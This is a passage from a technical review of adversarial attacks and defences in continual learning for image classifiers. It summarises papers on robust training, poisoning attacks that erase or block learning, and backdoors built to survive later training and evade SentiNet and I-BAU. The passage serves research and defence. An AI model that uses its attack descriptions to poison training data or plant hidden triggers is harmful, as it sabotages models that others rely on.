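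The benefit varies with the model and the data. Under AutoAttack, the full method raised accuracy from 15.5% to 18.4% in the experiment above. With ordinary adversarial training and 5,120 stored images, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 30.5%. A vision transformer with 200 stored images gained the most, from 17.7% to 30.2%. On Split Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy stayed below 3% with or without the method.

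Selecting which images to store, with no other change, barely affected accuracy under PGD in the class-incremental setting (15.7% to 15.5%) but raised it from 51.3% to 59.5% in the task-incremental setting. Better-chosen images may help only when the learner is not also suppressing the old classes.

Mi and colleagues also tested adaptive versions of PGD and AutoAttack, which computed perturbations from the calibrated logits. On Split CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, accuracy was 41.8% under the adaptive AutoAttack and 18.4% under the plain version. They acknowledge that the adaptation weakened the attack. A real attacker would use the plain version, so the lower figure is the relevant measure of robustness.

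### Keeping old outputs out of the new task's loss

Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, describe the same conflict between attacked new images and old classes. Their method, FLAIR, computes the classification loss only on the outputs for new classes, so this loss no longer pushes on the outputs for old classes. A separate distillation loss trains the old-class outputs to match the previous model's outputs for the same attacked image.

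In the ship example, training only keeps the cat score where the previous model had it, and the ship label does not push that score down. Adding distillation to the usual loss instead creates a conflict, because the usual loss lowers the old class's score while distillation works to preserve it. Methods that did this without stored images lost about 72 points of accuracy under PGD to forgetting on Split CIFAR-10, as much as plain adversarial training.

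FLAIR also tries to preserve flatness, meaning that a robust network's output barely changes when its input moves slightly. Cho and colleagues found that this property fades on old tasks as new ones arrive. For a small perturbation δ, the change in output is approximately

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH(x)δ,

where ∇f and H are the first and second derivatives with respect to the input. FLAIR penalises differences between this change in the current model and the same change in the previous one. It needs only the models' outputs, so it avoids calculating H, which would be very expensive. The penalty applies only in the direction of the attack, and only on images the learner still has.

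Cho and colleagues found that FLAIR reduced how far the input gradient on each old task had moved by the end of training on Split CIFAR-10. The average shift was 1.64 with plain adversarial training, 0.96 with FLAIR without its flatness penalty, and 0.58 when the penalty was included.

The last component, added in FLAIR+, applies varied random alterations to the training images, because adversarial training needs more varied data than ordinary training. The table compares FLAIR and FLAIR+ with other methods on Split CIFAR-10. Accuracy is in per cent, and robust backward transfer, measured under PGD, is in percentage points.

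| Method | Stored images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Robust backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 0 | 18.98 | 16.27 | −72.36 |
| FLAIR | 0 | 43.64 | 17.02 | −22.09 |
| FLAIR+ | 0 | 44.22 | 20.46 | −24.66 |
| iCaRL with adversarial training | 2,000 | 57.78 | 25.87 | −13.51 |
| FLAIR | 2,000 | 63.81 | 27.65 | −12.08 |
| FLAIR+ | 2,000 | 61.29 | 30.06 | −12.49 |

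Without stored images, FLAIR forgets 50 points less than plain adversarial training, but its average score under AutoAttack is less than one point higher. The plain model's score comes almost entirely from the last task, while FLAIR's comes from more of the tasks. FLAIR is therefore better for a user who still needs the earlier tasks, although the average doesn't show this.

Much of FLAIR+'s lead comes from the altered images, which other methods can use too. When Cho and colleagues gave them to LUCIR, another replay method, it reached 29.81% under AutoAttack on Split CIFAR-10, 0.25 points behind FLAIR+. Repeated runs of FLAIR+ without stored images differed by about 0.4 points, so this gap may be due to chance. On Split CIFAR-100, iCaRL with the altered images reached 13.6%, against 14.4% for FLAIR+. FLAIR+ had a clearer advantage on photographs of house numbers, where it reached 40.1%,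 against 33.2% for the next best method.

FLAIR must keep a copy of the previous model during training and run it on every batch. The evaluation is fairly demanding, using AutoAttack at the usual limit of 8/255, but it includes no attack designed for FLAIR. Cho and colleagues also searched over settings for every method and reported the best results, which may make all the methods look better than they are.

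### Freezing the response to small changes

Saha and colleagues' gradient projection memory keeps a layer's response to old inputs nearly fixed without storing any images. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) introduced double gradient projection, which is also meant to keep that response's sensitivity to pixel changes fixed.

It starts from a defence that makes the network smooth. Input gradient regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the image, so that small changes to the pixels have little effect. To preserve this smoothness, every later change ΔW to a layer's weights should satisfy two conditions for each old image:

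ΔW·u = 0 and ΔW·(∂u/∂xⱼ) = 0 for every pixel j,

where u is the input to that layer and xⱼ is the value of pixel j. The first condition is ordinary gradient projection. The second preserves the layer's share of the derivative. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the final output to a pixel is a product with one factor for each layer, so if every factor stays the same, the network stays as smooth as it was.

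The second condition would stop the first layer from ever changing again. The layer's input is the image itself, so ∂u/∂xⱼ picks out a single pixel and the condition forces ΔW to be zero. The method instead gives each task its own first layer, which requires knowing which task each test image belongs to.

The full second condition also involves one vector for every pixel of every image. To make the calculation practical, the method adds up the derivatives over all pixels and preserves only the sum. Sensitivity could rise at one pixel and fall at another without changing the sum, so the practical version gives a much weaker guarantee than the full condition.

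On Permuted MNIST, where each of ten tasks shuffles the digits' pixels differently, the method kept 81.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.4% for gradient projection memory with the same defence. On Split CIFAR-100 the gap was only about two points, 36.6% compared with 34.4%. The researchers limited attacks on colour images to 2/255, a quarter of the usual size, because at typical limits every method lost much of its robustness after two or three new tasks.

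Protecting a second set of directions reduces plasticity because it leaves less room for new tasks. The paper's discussion reports slightly lower clean accuracy than gradient projection memory on Split CIFAR-100, but the exact figure is uncertain. The published table gives 48.0% on clean images and 67.2% under FGSM, and it is implausible that accuracy would be higher under attack. The supplement to *SHIELD* assumes that the two columns were swapped, but swapping them would put the method nine points ahead of gradient projection memory on clean images, which contradicts the paper's discussion. The AutoAttack results do not have this problem.

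### A generated network for each task

*SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) gives each task its own classifier without storing all the classifiers. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to generate each classifier from a short vector that represents the task. When a new task arrives, a penalty discourages changes to the weights the hypernetwork generates for earlier tasks. The method stores the task vectors but no old images.

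For robustness, SHIELD uses interval bound propagation instead of PGD. This method passes a box of possible inputs through the network and calculates a lower and an upper bound for each score. If a layer's inputs have centre μ and radius r, its outputs have centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where W is the layer's weight matrix, b is its bias, and |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. SHIELD then applies the activation function to both ends of each interval.

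In a simple example, an image has two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Score A is the first pixel minus the second, and score B is half the second pixel. Score A is 0.4 and can change by up to 0.2, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Score B lies between 0.05 and 0.15. The lowest possible A is higher than the highest possible B, so no attack within the limit, even one not yet invented, can change the answer from A to B. This guarantee is called a certificate, and the gap of 0.05 between the two bounds is called the margin.

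In deep networks the boxes tend to become too large, because the calculation ignores how the values inside a layer depend on one another. A network can therefore be robust without having a certificate. Interval MixUp, a method from Krukowski and colleagues, keeps the boxes smaller by training on blends of two images. If the first image's share of the blend is λ, the box has radius |2λ − 1|ε. A blend of 90% and 10% has 80% of the full radius, and an equal blend has a radius of zero.

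A certificate applies to one set of weights, so later training can invalidate it. Krukowski and colleagues state that an old image keeps its certificate if later training changes each of its scores by no more than half the margin. As printed, this condition is not sufficient, because it measures the change only at the unperturbed image. Suppose the image is a single pixel with value x = 0, which an attacker can change by up to 0.1, and the scores are 0.1 + 0.5x for the correct class and 0 for the other. The correct class's score cannot fall below 0.05, so the image has a certificate. If later training changes that score to 0.1 + 2x, its value at x = 0 is still 0.1, but an attacker who moves the pixel to −0.1 lowers it to −0.1, and the classifier errs. The condition would be sufficient if it limited changes in the upper and lower bounds on the scores.

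The supplement reports that between 95.6% and 99.0% of certified images meet the printed condition after the last task, depending on the benchmark. For the same reason, these figures do not show that the certificates survived. Recalculating the bounds with the new weights is a better test and takes little computation. Krukowski and colleagues also do this, and find that with Interval MixUp the share of images with a correct, certified answer is close to ordinary accuracy. However, certificates at the training radius do not cover the AutoAttack perturbations. The training radius was about 1.3/255 on Split CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack used 2/255, and about 2.6/255 on the MNIST streams, where it used 20/255.

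In the task-incremental setting, SHIELD with Interval MixUp kept 63.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on Split CIFAR-100, against 36.6% for double gradient projection. On Split miniImageNet, which has larger photographs, it kept 57.9% against 32.1%. On Permuted MNIST it was slightly behind, at 80.1% against 81.6%. Krukowski and colleagues took the competing results from the earlier paper, which used different networks, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

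Some of SHIELD's advantage probably comes from keeping tasks separate. On a 40-task version of Tiny-ImageNet, a hypernetwork without interval training kept 46.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, and SHIELD raised this to 51.8%. When Krukowski and colleagues replaced the hypernetwork with EWC but kept the interval training, clean accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 fell from 67.5% to 16.0%.

The paper's main table understates how well SHIELD retains old tasks because it mixes units. It lists clean backward transfer on Split CIFAR-100 as −0.41 for SHIELD and −0.13 for double gradient projection. The −0.13 is a fraction, equal to a loss of 13 percentage points. SHIELD's −0.41 must already be in percentage points, a loss of less than half a point, because the supplement lists −8.39 for SHIELD in another experiment, which is impossible for a fraction.

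All these results depend on the model knowing which task an input belongs to. In the class-incremental setting, SHIELD runs the classifiers for all tasks and uses the most confident one's answer. On Split CIFAR-100, this gave 23.1% clean accuracy and 15.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. The certificate covers each classifier's answer but not the choice between classifiers. An attacker could try to make the wrong classifier more confident, and the supplement describes no attack designed to do this.

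### How demanding the tests were

All four methods faced AutoAttack, but under different conditions.

| Method | Attack limit on colour images | Needs to know the task | Attack designed for the defence | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit calibration and robustness-aware replay | 8/255 | no | yes, but weaker than the plain attack | no |
| FLAIR | 8/255 | no | no | no |
| Double gradient projection | 2/255 | yes | no | no |
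| SHIELD | 2/255 | for its main results | no | yes, for a known task |

On Split CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, SHIELD reached 63.1% accuracy and FLAIR+ reached 14.4%, but we can't rank the methods by these results because the test conditions differed. SHIELD was tested with the task known, which left ten possible classes, while FLAIR+ was tested on all 100 classes at once, with perturbations up to four times as large.

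The lack of strong adaptive attacks matters less for some defences than for others. Logit calibration and FLAIR change only the training. The final model is an ordinary network with no extra mechanism that could mislead an attack, so AutoAttack should give a reasonable estimate of its robustness. Class-incremental SHIELD adds a classifier-selection step that a standard attack may not exploit.

Testing against PGD alone can greatly overstate robustness. In the 2024 experiments on Permuted MNIST, gradient episodic memory, which uses stored examples to block updates that would raise their loss, kept 75.5% accuracy under PGD but 12.1% under AutoAttack.

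### Robustness can disappear before accuracy

Those experiments are also clear evidence that a network can lose robustness on a task it can still perform. Every learner used input gradient regularisation. The table shows how many points each learner lost on earlier Permuted MNIST tasks between learning them and the end of training.

| Method | Loss on clean images | Loss under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
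| Gradient episodic memory | 1 | 73 |
| EWC | 12 | 47 |
| Gradient projection memory | 1 | 11 |
| Double gradient projection | 1 | 1 |

The pattern resembles Pi0's under natural perturbations. But no study here tested natural corruptions alongside attacks, so these results do not show that the two losses have the same cause.

The evidence that a defence can speed up forgetting comes mainly from Mi and colleagues, who trained the same learners with and without adversarial training. They tested four replay methods on Split CIFAR-10 with two memory sizes. Adversarial training increased clean forgetting in all eight cases, by 8 to 19 points when averaged over the class-incremental and task-incremental settings. A larger memory did not always reduce the effect. With 5,120 stored images in the class-incremental setting, X-DER, an extended form of dark experience replay, lost 4 points of clean accuracy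 to forgetting without adversarial training and 39 points with it.

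## Poisoned tasks and what they damage

A poisoner alters the training data to erase old knowledge, block new learning or plant a hidden behaviour. In the experiments on adversarial robustness, by contrast, attackers changed only the test inputs.

Most published attacks on continual learners are designed to erase what the model learned earlier, and nearly all the experiments use small image benchmarks. Related attacks imitate concept drift, contaminate the unlabelled inputs that a deployed model adapts to, or are hidden in the fine-tuning data of language models.

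### Mislabelled images and a disguise for them

The simplest way to make a learner forget an old task is label flipping, in which the attacker gives images from that task wrong labels and mixes them into the data of later tasks. Liu and Ditzler (2023) tested this in *PACOL* on streams of five tasks, with task 1 as the target and the poison in tasks 4 and 5. The attacker needs some of task 1's images but no access to the model.

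One learner used generative replay, in which a second network produces imitations of old images. With clean data, it ended with 87% accuracy on task 1 of Split MNIST. Mislabelled images cut this to 23% when they made up 1% of the training data, and to 4% when they made up 5%. Guessing between two digits would give about 50%, so the network had probably learned the swapped labels and could still tell the digits apart.

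Mislabelled images are easy to spot, because images from task 1 look out of place in task 4. PACOL leaves every label correct and makes small changes to images of the current task. It chooses the changes so that training on these images pushes the weights in almost the same direction as training on mislabelled old ones:

min over x̃ of dist( ∇L(x̃, y), ∇L(x_old, y_wrong) ), with every pixel of x̃ within ε of the original.

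Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker knows the weights. In the weakest, the attacker doesn't know the architecture and computes the gradients on a substitute model trained on images like those of the target task.

The table gives the percentage accuracy on task 1 at the end of training with 5% poison. Rotation MNIST rotates the digits by a different angle in each task, and SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. Synaptic intelligence, a method related to EWC, estimates each weight's importance during training.

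| Learner and stream | Clean data | PACOL, weights known | PACOL, model unknown | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, Rotation MNIST | 63.2 | 55.7 | 59.6 | 33.0 |
| Synaptic intelligence, Rotation MNIST | 54.5 | 42.4 | 47.0 | 21.4 |
| Generative replay, Split MNIST | 87.1 | 65.7 | 63.7 | 4.3 |
| Generative replay, Split SVHN | 71.0 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 14.7 |

PACOL does far less damage than label flipping. Neither attack did much damage on Split CIFAR-10, where 3% poison lowered accuracy from 78.3% to about 76% under PACOL and to 71.9% under label flipping. Liu and Ditzler did not test random noise of the same size, so some of PACOL's effect may come simply from degrading the images.

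PACOL's advantage is that filters miss most of its poisoned images. On a two-digit subset of Rotation MNIST, a simple distance filter with a budget of 5% caught 98% of the mislabelled images but only 8% of PACOL's. The best of four filters caught 18%. If the budget is the share of data the filter may discard, deleting images at random would have caught 5%.

### Perturbations optimised for forgetting

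*Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that makes one old task fail while the others look normal. The attacker trains a network to add noise to the new task's images. When the learner trains on these images, the noise should raise its loss on the target task and leave its outputs on the other old tasks unchanged. The attacker must have the data of every task and know the learner's current weights and continual-learning method.

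On Permuted MNIST, EWC ended with 90.3% accuracy on task 1 after clean training. Random noise within the same limit lowered this to 86.6%, and the attack lowered it to 60.1%. For synaptic intelligence, the three figures were 91.0%, 91.5% and 51.9%. Accuracy on the other four tasks fell by at most 2.4 points, so an owner who checked only the newest task would not have noticed. On Split MNIST, the attack had little effect because EWC had already dropped to 43.2% on task 1 with clean data. Random noise lowered this to 41.3%, and the attack lowered it to 38.3%. Han and colleagues did not test any defences.

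Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), in *BrainWash*, removed the need for old data. Their attacker has the current weights and the images of the next task, and does not know which method the learner uses. The attack begins with model inversion, which searches for images that the network confidently assigns to each old class. These serve as rough substitutes for the old data. The attack then looks for a perturbation δ that solves

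max over δ of L_old(w̃(δ)), where w̃(δ) = argmin over w of L_new(w; x + δ) and no pixel changes by more than ε.

The attack searches for new images that make a learner trained on them do as badly as possible on the old tasks. An exact solution would have to trace the effect of δ through a whole training run, so the attack calculates its effect over only one training step. Against EWC on CIFAR-100, the attack caused about 28 points of forgetting with substitutes for the old images, and about the same with the real ones.

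Abbasi and colleagues distinguish a reckless attacker, who ignores performance on the new task, from a cautious one, who tries to preserve it to avoid making the owner suspicious. They tested five regularisation-based methods on three streams of photographs in the task-incremental setting. They also trained each learner on clean images and on images with uniform random noise. The table gives forgetting in percentage points, averaged over the 15 combinations of method and stream.

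| Images of the last task | Limit of 0.1 per pixel | Limit of 0.3 per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Random noise | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Cautious attack | 11.2 | 24.4 |
| Reckless attack | 14.2 | 27.1 |

At the smaller limit, random noise did no harm on average, so the extra forgetting comes from the attacker's choice of perturbation. At the larger limit, random noise alone caused over 40% as much extra forgetting as the reckless attack. With one method, Riemannian walk, noise on CIFAR-100 did more harm than the reckless attack (25.5 points against 21.6).

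The comparison slightly favours the attack, because an attacker can change every pixel by the full limit, while uniform noise has a typical size of only 58% of the limit. Both limits are also large, at about three times and almost ten times the usual 8/255 for attacks on colour photographs.

Abbasi and colleagues tried the obvious defence, strengthening EWC's penalty so that the old weights change less. This weakened the attack slightly but badly hurt the learner's overall performance. They did not test any replay method.

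### Attacks on replay

Replay should help against such attacks, because old examples pull the weights back, but it also gives the attacker something new to tamper with. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) summarises an attack on generative replay that Kang, Shi and Zhang published in 2023. The poisoned images carry a pattern that changes the label. The classifier learns the pattern, but the generative model cannot reproduce it, so the replayed images lack it. Labels then get switched during later tasks. The attacker needs the data of only one task and no access to the model.

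Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026), in *Amnesia*, leave all the data intact. Their attacker is an insider who controls only which stored examples the learner replays. The insider can't change images, labels or weights, or the number of examples per batch. An auditor also checks that the mix of classes in each batch stays close to the mix in memory. Within that limit, the attack picks the most harmful mix p:

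max over p of Σ_c u_c p_c, subject to D(p, p₀) ≤ δ,

where p₀ is the mix in memory, D measures the difference between two mixes, and u_c is a harm score for class c. The score is a running average of the loss on that class's replayed examples, which training systems often log anyway.

The table shows results on Split CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images. ER-ACE and the other two variants are extensions of plain experience replay.

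| Learner | Final accuracy, normal → attacked (%) | Forgetting, normal → attacked (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 50.4 → 29.3 | 55.1 → 82.7 |
| Supervised contrastive replay | 59.6 → 31.1 | 38.9 → 78.2 |
| Dark experience replay, extended version | 64.0 → 33.1 | 29.1 → 69.1 |
| ER-ACE | 65.2 → 34.2 | 15.2 → 56.9 |

These effects are large, but the paper's explanation does not account for them. One version of the attack measures D by total variation, the share of the batch that has moved from one class to another. A batch contains 50 stored images, so moving one of them uses a fifth of the permitted change. Against ER-ACE, the change in 95% of the batches was at most 4% of the permitted amount, which is less than moving one image would require. The class mix therefore barely changed, but accuracy fell by half, to 32.3%.

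The choice of images within each class might be responsible, since the attack favours high-loss images and the auditor doesn't check for this. However, when Sharshar and colleagues kept only the preference for high-loss examples, ER-ACE improved to 68.6%. When they kept only the limit on the class mix, ER-ACE dropped to about 45%, although by their own formula the sampler should then have behaved normally. So the experiments suggest that tampering with the sampler is dangerous, but they don't show why.

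Sharshar and colleagues propose tamper-proof logs of the sampler's choices and audits that look beyond class counts. They tested neither.

### An attacker who sees only the current task

Pawlak and colleagues assume the weakest attacker, who supplies the data for one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. Because the attacker can't compute gradients, they apply a standard corruption, such as blur, and leave the labels unchanged. In one version, the attacker blurs the whole task. In the other, called "bait", the attacker blurs only half of the classes, so the network can learn to tell the classes apart by whether they are blurred.

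Their main learner is Learning without Forgetting, which stores no images. As it trains on new images, it keeps its outputs for the old classes close to the previous model's outputs on the same images. The table shows final percent accuracy on class-incremental Split CIFAR-10, which has two classes per task, with the blur in task 3.

| Training | Task 3 images | Tasks 1–2 | Task 3 | Tasks 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
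| In sequence | clean | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 |
| In sequence | both classes blurred | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 |
| In sequence | one class blurred | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 |
| All data at once | clean | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| All data at once | one class blurred | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 |

Blurring the images of one class lowered the sequential learner's performance by 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 points on later ones. The same blurred images did not harm other tasks when the network trained on all tasks at once. The damage to clean tasks therefore comes from learning the poisoned task in isolation.

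The replay results support this explanation. With 2,000 stored images, the blurred class changed accuracy on the other tasks by half a point or less, though accuracy on the poisoned task fell sharply. Pawlak and colleagues point out that this test favors replay, because only one task is poisoned, so every stored image from earlier tasks is clean. The EWC results show a floor effect instead. Final accuracy was only 18.2% with clean data and 18.6% with the whole task blurred.

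The experiment is also evidence about natural shift in training data, because nobody optimised the blur against the learner. A dataset in which one class came from a badly focused camera would cause the same damage.

The attacks on old knowledge compare as follows.

| Attack | Data the attacker needs | Access to the model | Share of the task altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | images of the old task | none | 1–5% |
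| PACOL | the new task and images like the old task's | full to none | 1–5% |
| Noise aimed at one old task | every task | weights and method | all |
| BrainWash | the new task | weights | all, in the main tests |
| Amnesia | labels and logged losses of stored examples | control of the replay sampler | none |
| Blur in one task | the new task | none | half or all of the classes |

Attacks now require less access, but an attacker who knows less has to alter more of the data. In the "bait" attack on CIFAR-100, corrupting 80% of the images in the chosen classes did much less damage than corrupting all of them, and the mildest blur had almost no effect. This attacker must supply practically all of a class's images, which is unlikely when engineers pool all their data but plausible when a single supplier provides the data for a small task.

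### Detecting a poisoned task and undoing it

An owner who monitors accuracy may not notice the blur. Without a separate clean test set, the owner has to validate on held-out images from the new data, which are blurred too. Pawlak and colleagues found that validation accuracy looked reasonable while accuracy on clean test images was much lower.

One proposed defence is to save the weights before each task, test for poison afterwards and restore the saved weights if the test is positive. The test runs the task's images through both the saved and the newly trained network. It measures how far each layer's average activation has moved and keeps a running total across the layers. In experiments, this total grew faster for poisoned tasks than for clean ones. The model's owner sets the alarm threshold by training several times on an early task that is assumed to be clean.

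With the best of five thresholds, the test caught 85% of fully blurred tasks and 70% of tasks with half of the classes blurred. The paper describes the test set as 92% clean, but the percentages it reports fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, with one false alarm. If 8% of tasks were poisoned, each with half of its classes blurred, about a quarter of the alarms would be false at these rates. The results are somewhat optimistic because Pawlak and colleagues picked the best threshold on the same tasks they used for the evaluation.

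The evaluation covered only detection, so it is unknown how well a learner performs after repeated rollbacks. Each rollback also discards whatever the learner gained from the task, so after a false alarm the learner is missing a set of genuine classes.

### Blocking new learning

The 13.7-point fall on tasks 4 and 5 in the blur experiment shows that poison can harm tasks the learner has not yet seen. The strength of the protection against forgetting affects how the harm is divided between earlier and later tasks. When Pawlak and colleagues made the pull towards the previous model's outputs ten times as strong on CIFAR-100, the accuracy loss on later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but the loss on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1. Stronger protection preserves more accuracy on earlier tasks, so there is more to lose, which may explain part of the increase.

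Kluss and Bunzel made new learning the target in August 2026, a year after the blur experiments had measured harm to later tasks. Their learners see ten tasks with one class each. The attacker picks a victim task and alters either that task or one before it, in six ways:

- **Label exchange** gives the images of an earlier task the victim's label, so that the learner first meets the label "9" on pictures of a 2.
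- **Image exchange** keeps the earlier task's label and replaces its images with the victim's.
- **Attraction** perturbs images with PGD to lower the loss between them and the other task's label, which pulls the two classes together inside the network. One version perturbs the victim's own images and the other perturbs those of the preceding task.
- **Repulsion** raises that loss instead, to push the classes apart, and has the same two versions.

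They tested all six on CIFAR-10 against iCaRL, ER-ACE and dynamically expandable representation, which freezes its old feature extractors and adds a new one for each task. In these tests, the victim task always came directly after the altered task, unless the attacker altered the victim task itself.

| Attack | Data altered | Accuracy on the victim task |
|---|---|---|
| Label exchange | preceding task | down by up to 40 points |
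| Image exchange | preceding task | partly down for iCaRL and ER-ACE, little change for dynamically expandable representation |
| Attraction | victim task | near zero |
| Repulsion | victim task | near zero, with one exception |
| Attraction | preceding task | mostly small changes, and a rise in five of eight cases for iCaRL |
| Repulsion | preceding task | down by up to 10 points, with some clear rises |

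The near-zero results are weak evidence about continual learning in particular, because the attacker altered the victim's own training data, which can also ruin an ordinary classifier. The perturbations were also sizable. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the permitted change spread evenly over an image is about 0.11 per value, more than three times 8/255. Kluss and Bunzel compared the attacks with clean training but not with random noise, so it is unclear how much of the loss an equally large natural disturbance would cause.

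Poisoning one task by label exchange can clearly block the learning of a later task whose data are clean. In tests of every pair of MNIST tasks against iCaRL, the attack lowered accuracy on the later task by up to 62 points, and the distance between the two tasks had no consistent effect. Replay may help the attack, since the memory can keep supplying images of 2s labeled "9" while the model trains on real 9s.

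Image exchange lowered accuracy on MNIST by up to 60 points. It worked best when the attacker altered the first task and the victim came last, and had little effect on neighbouring tasks. On CIFAR-10 it mainly increased forgetting of old knowledge, by up to about 25 points.

Both exchanges alter an entire task, so anyone who looked at a few labelled images would notice them. The subtler attacks on a preceding task mostly failed to block learning of the next one. Attraction raised ER-ACE's accuracy on one victim task by more than 20 points, and learners forgot less on average under repulsion than with clean training. Both attacks severely reduced accuracy on the poisoned task itself, by up to 70 points for repulsion.

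The paper reports 4,480 runs, though the rows of its table add up to 4,500. Half of the runs are comparison runs without an attack. Every run presents the classes in the same order, so the results may depend on which classes are neighbours, and Kluss and Bunzel acknowledge that they had no time to test other orders. They tested no defence, but they suggest that unlearning methods, which try to remove the influence of particular training data, might repair a poisoned model.

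### Backdoors that survive later training

Continual learning makes it hard to keep a backdoor in a model, because training on later tasks changes the weights and can make the model forget the backdoor. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three well-known kinds of backdoor during the first task of Split CIFAR-10. In their examples, the model's attention moved from the trigger to the object in the picture within a few tasks, and the backdoors stopped working. With Learning without Forgetting as the training method, the backdoors succeeded 73% to 75% of the time, averaged over the five tasks.

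They then designed two backdoors to last. One relies on tampered training code that the victim uses for every task. The other needs control over the training of a single task, after which the victim trains normally. Both require the attacker to change the loss function, not just poison the data. A developer could be exposed by downloading someone else's code or pretrained weights.

In the single-task version, the attacker minimises

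L(triggered images, attacker's label) + max(0, L(clean images, correct labels) − ε).

The left-hand term trains the model to respond to the backdoor. The other term takes effect only when the loss on clean images exceeds ε, which keeps accuracy on those images acceptable. The attack also concentrates the backdoor in weights that are important for the task, because later training tends to change those weights less.

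The table gives results, in per cent, for the single-task version. The learners know which task each input belongs to. Context-dependent gating switches on a different set of units for each task.

| Learner | Backdoor success, Split CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, without → with backdoor | Backdoor success, Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic intelligence | 90 | 81 → 80 | 93 |
| EWC | 90 | 86 → 82 | 89 |
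| Context-dependent gating | 82 | 86 → 78 | 92 |
| Learning without forgetting | 90 | 88 → 83 | 93 |
| Deep generative replay | 89 | 64 → 63 | 91 |
| A-GEM | 93 | 91 → 88 | 85 |

The backdoor survived in every learner and lowered clean accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 by between one and eight points. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger losses. The success rates need to be compared with a baseline, because tasks in Split CIFAR-10 have only two classes and a model that ignores the trigger will still give the attacker's label to some images. The 73% to 75% success rate for ordinary backdoors is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

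### How protection against forgetting can preserve a backdoor

Methods that prevent forgetting can also preserve a backdoor. EWC protects each weight according to Fᵢ, its importance to the old task, regardless of what else the weight does. If a backdoor depends on weights with a large Fᵢ, the penalty preserves the backdoor along with the task. Replay can have a similar effect if the memory contains triggered images with the attacker's label, because the learner then rehearses the backdoor.

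An experiment with A-GEM supports this account's claim about important weights. Guo and colleagues picked 200 units that mattered for task 1 and 200 at random, then trained on four more tasks. The weights of the important units changed by 0.05 on average and those of the random units by 0.36. A backdoor in the important units kept working, while one in the random units began to fail with the next task. A-GEM doesn't penalize weight changes, so important weights can change little even without such a penalty.

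The evidence that anti-forgetting methods make backdoors last longer is weaker. Weights changed less under regularisation-based methods than under replay, yet the backdoor succeeded about equally often, averaging 91% and 89% respectively on the larger of two networks. Guo and colleagues had adjusted the attack to use more weights against replay, which may have evened out the success rates. The ordinary backdoors also faded under Learning without Forgetting and generative replay, so a method that protects old tasks doesn't necessarily protect every backdoor. A direct test would plant the same backdoor and vary only the strength of the protection against forgetting.

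Existing defences barely reduced the attack's success. SentiNet looks for a region of the image that determines the answer wherever it appears, and I-BAU searches for small changes that activate a backdoor and retrains the model to ignore them. Success fell from 90% to 89.5% with SentiNet and to 88% with I-BAU, which also lowered clean accuracy by four points. Guo and colleagues had modified the attack to evade each defence. This is the right test for an attacker who knows the defence, but it doesn't show how well the defences work against an attacker who doesn't, and it covers only one learner on one stream.

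## Telling an attack from a genuine change

A learner must accept some unfamiliar data to adapt when the world changes, but if it accepts all of it, it will also learn whatever an attacker supplies. Any defence that discards suspicious tasks, such as the rollback that Pawlak and colleagues proposed, risks discarding genuine changes too.

Researchers studying data streams encountered the problem of telling attacks from genuine changes before those working on deep continual learning did. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) used the term "adversarial drift" for attacks on test inputs. It noted that this drift depends on the deployed classifier, whereas most drift detectors assume that drift is independent of the classifier. In 2020, Korycki and Krawczyk were the first to describe the problem for poisoned training data.

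### Fake drift in a data stream

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two kinds of attack. In an instance-based attack, the attacker scatters individual bad records through the stream, such as ones with flipped labels. Outlier filters may catch these records when they are rare. The records do not usually set off a drift alarm, but they distort the learner's response to real change. In a concept-based attack, the poisoned records form a group with a consistent pattern that looks like the start of a new distribution, so outlier filters miss them. The attacker has to know the genuine data well to build such a group.

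Fake drift can do three kinds of harm:

- **False adaptation.** During a stable period, the learner replaces a good model with one that fits the poison, and spends time and computing power doing so.
- **Blocked adaptation.** During a real change, the poison contradicts the genuine new data, and the learner adapts slowly or not at all.
- **Wasted labelling.** Many systems can afford labels for only a few records and choose the ones that look most informative. Poisoned records look informative because they seem to come from a new distribution. Even if the expert recognises them as fake, the money and time are gone.

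Korycki and Krawczyk separate the two kinds of drift by assuming that a genuine change grows until it dominates the stream, while an attack comes and goes and makes up a small share of the data. This assumption fails against an attacker who can keep supplying data.

### A detector based on reconstruction error

Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses each record into a hidden layer and then tries to rebuild the record from it. The network learns the current distribution, so it rebuilds familiar records well and unfamiliar ones badly. For a record with features xᵢ and label indicators yₖ, the reconstruction error is

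R = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σₖ (yₖ − ỹₖ)² ),

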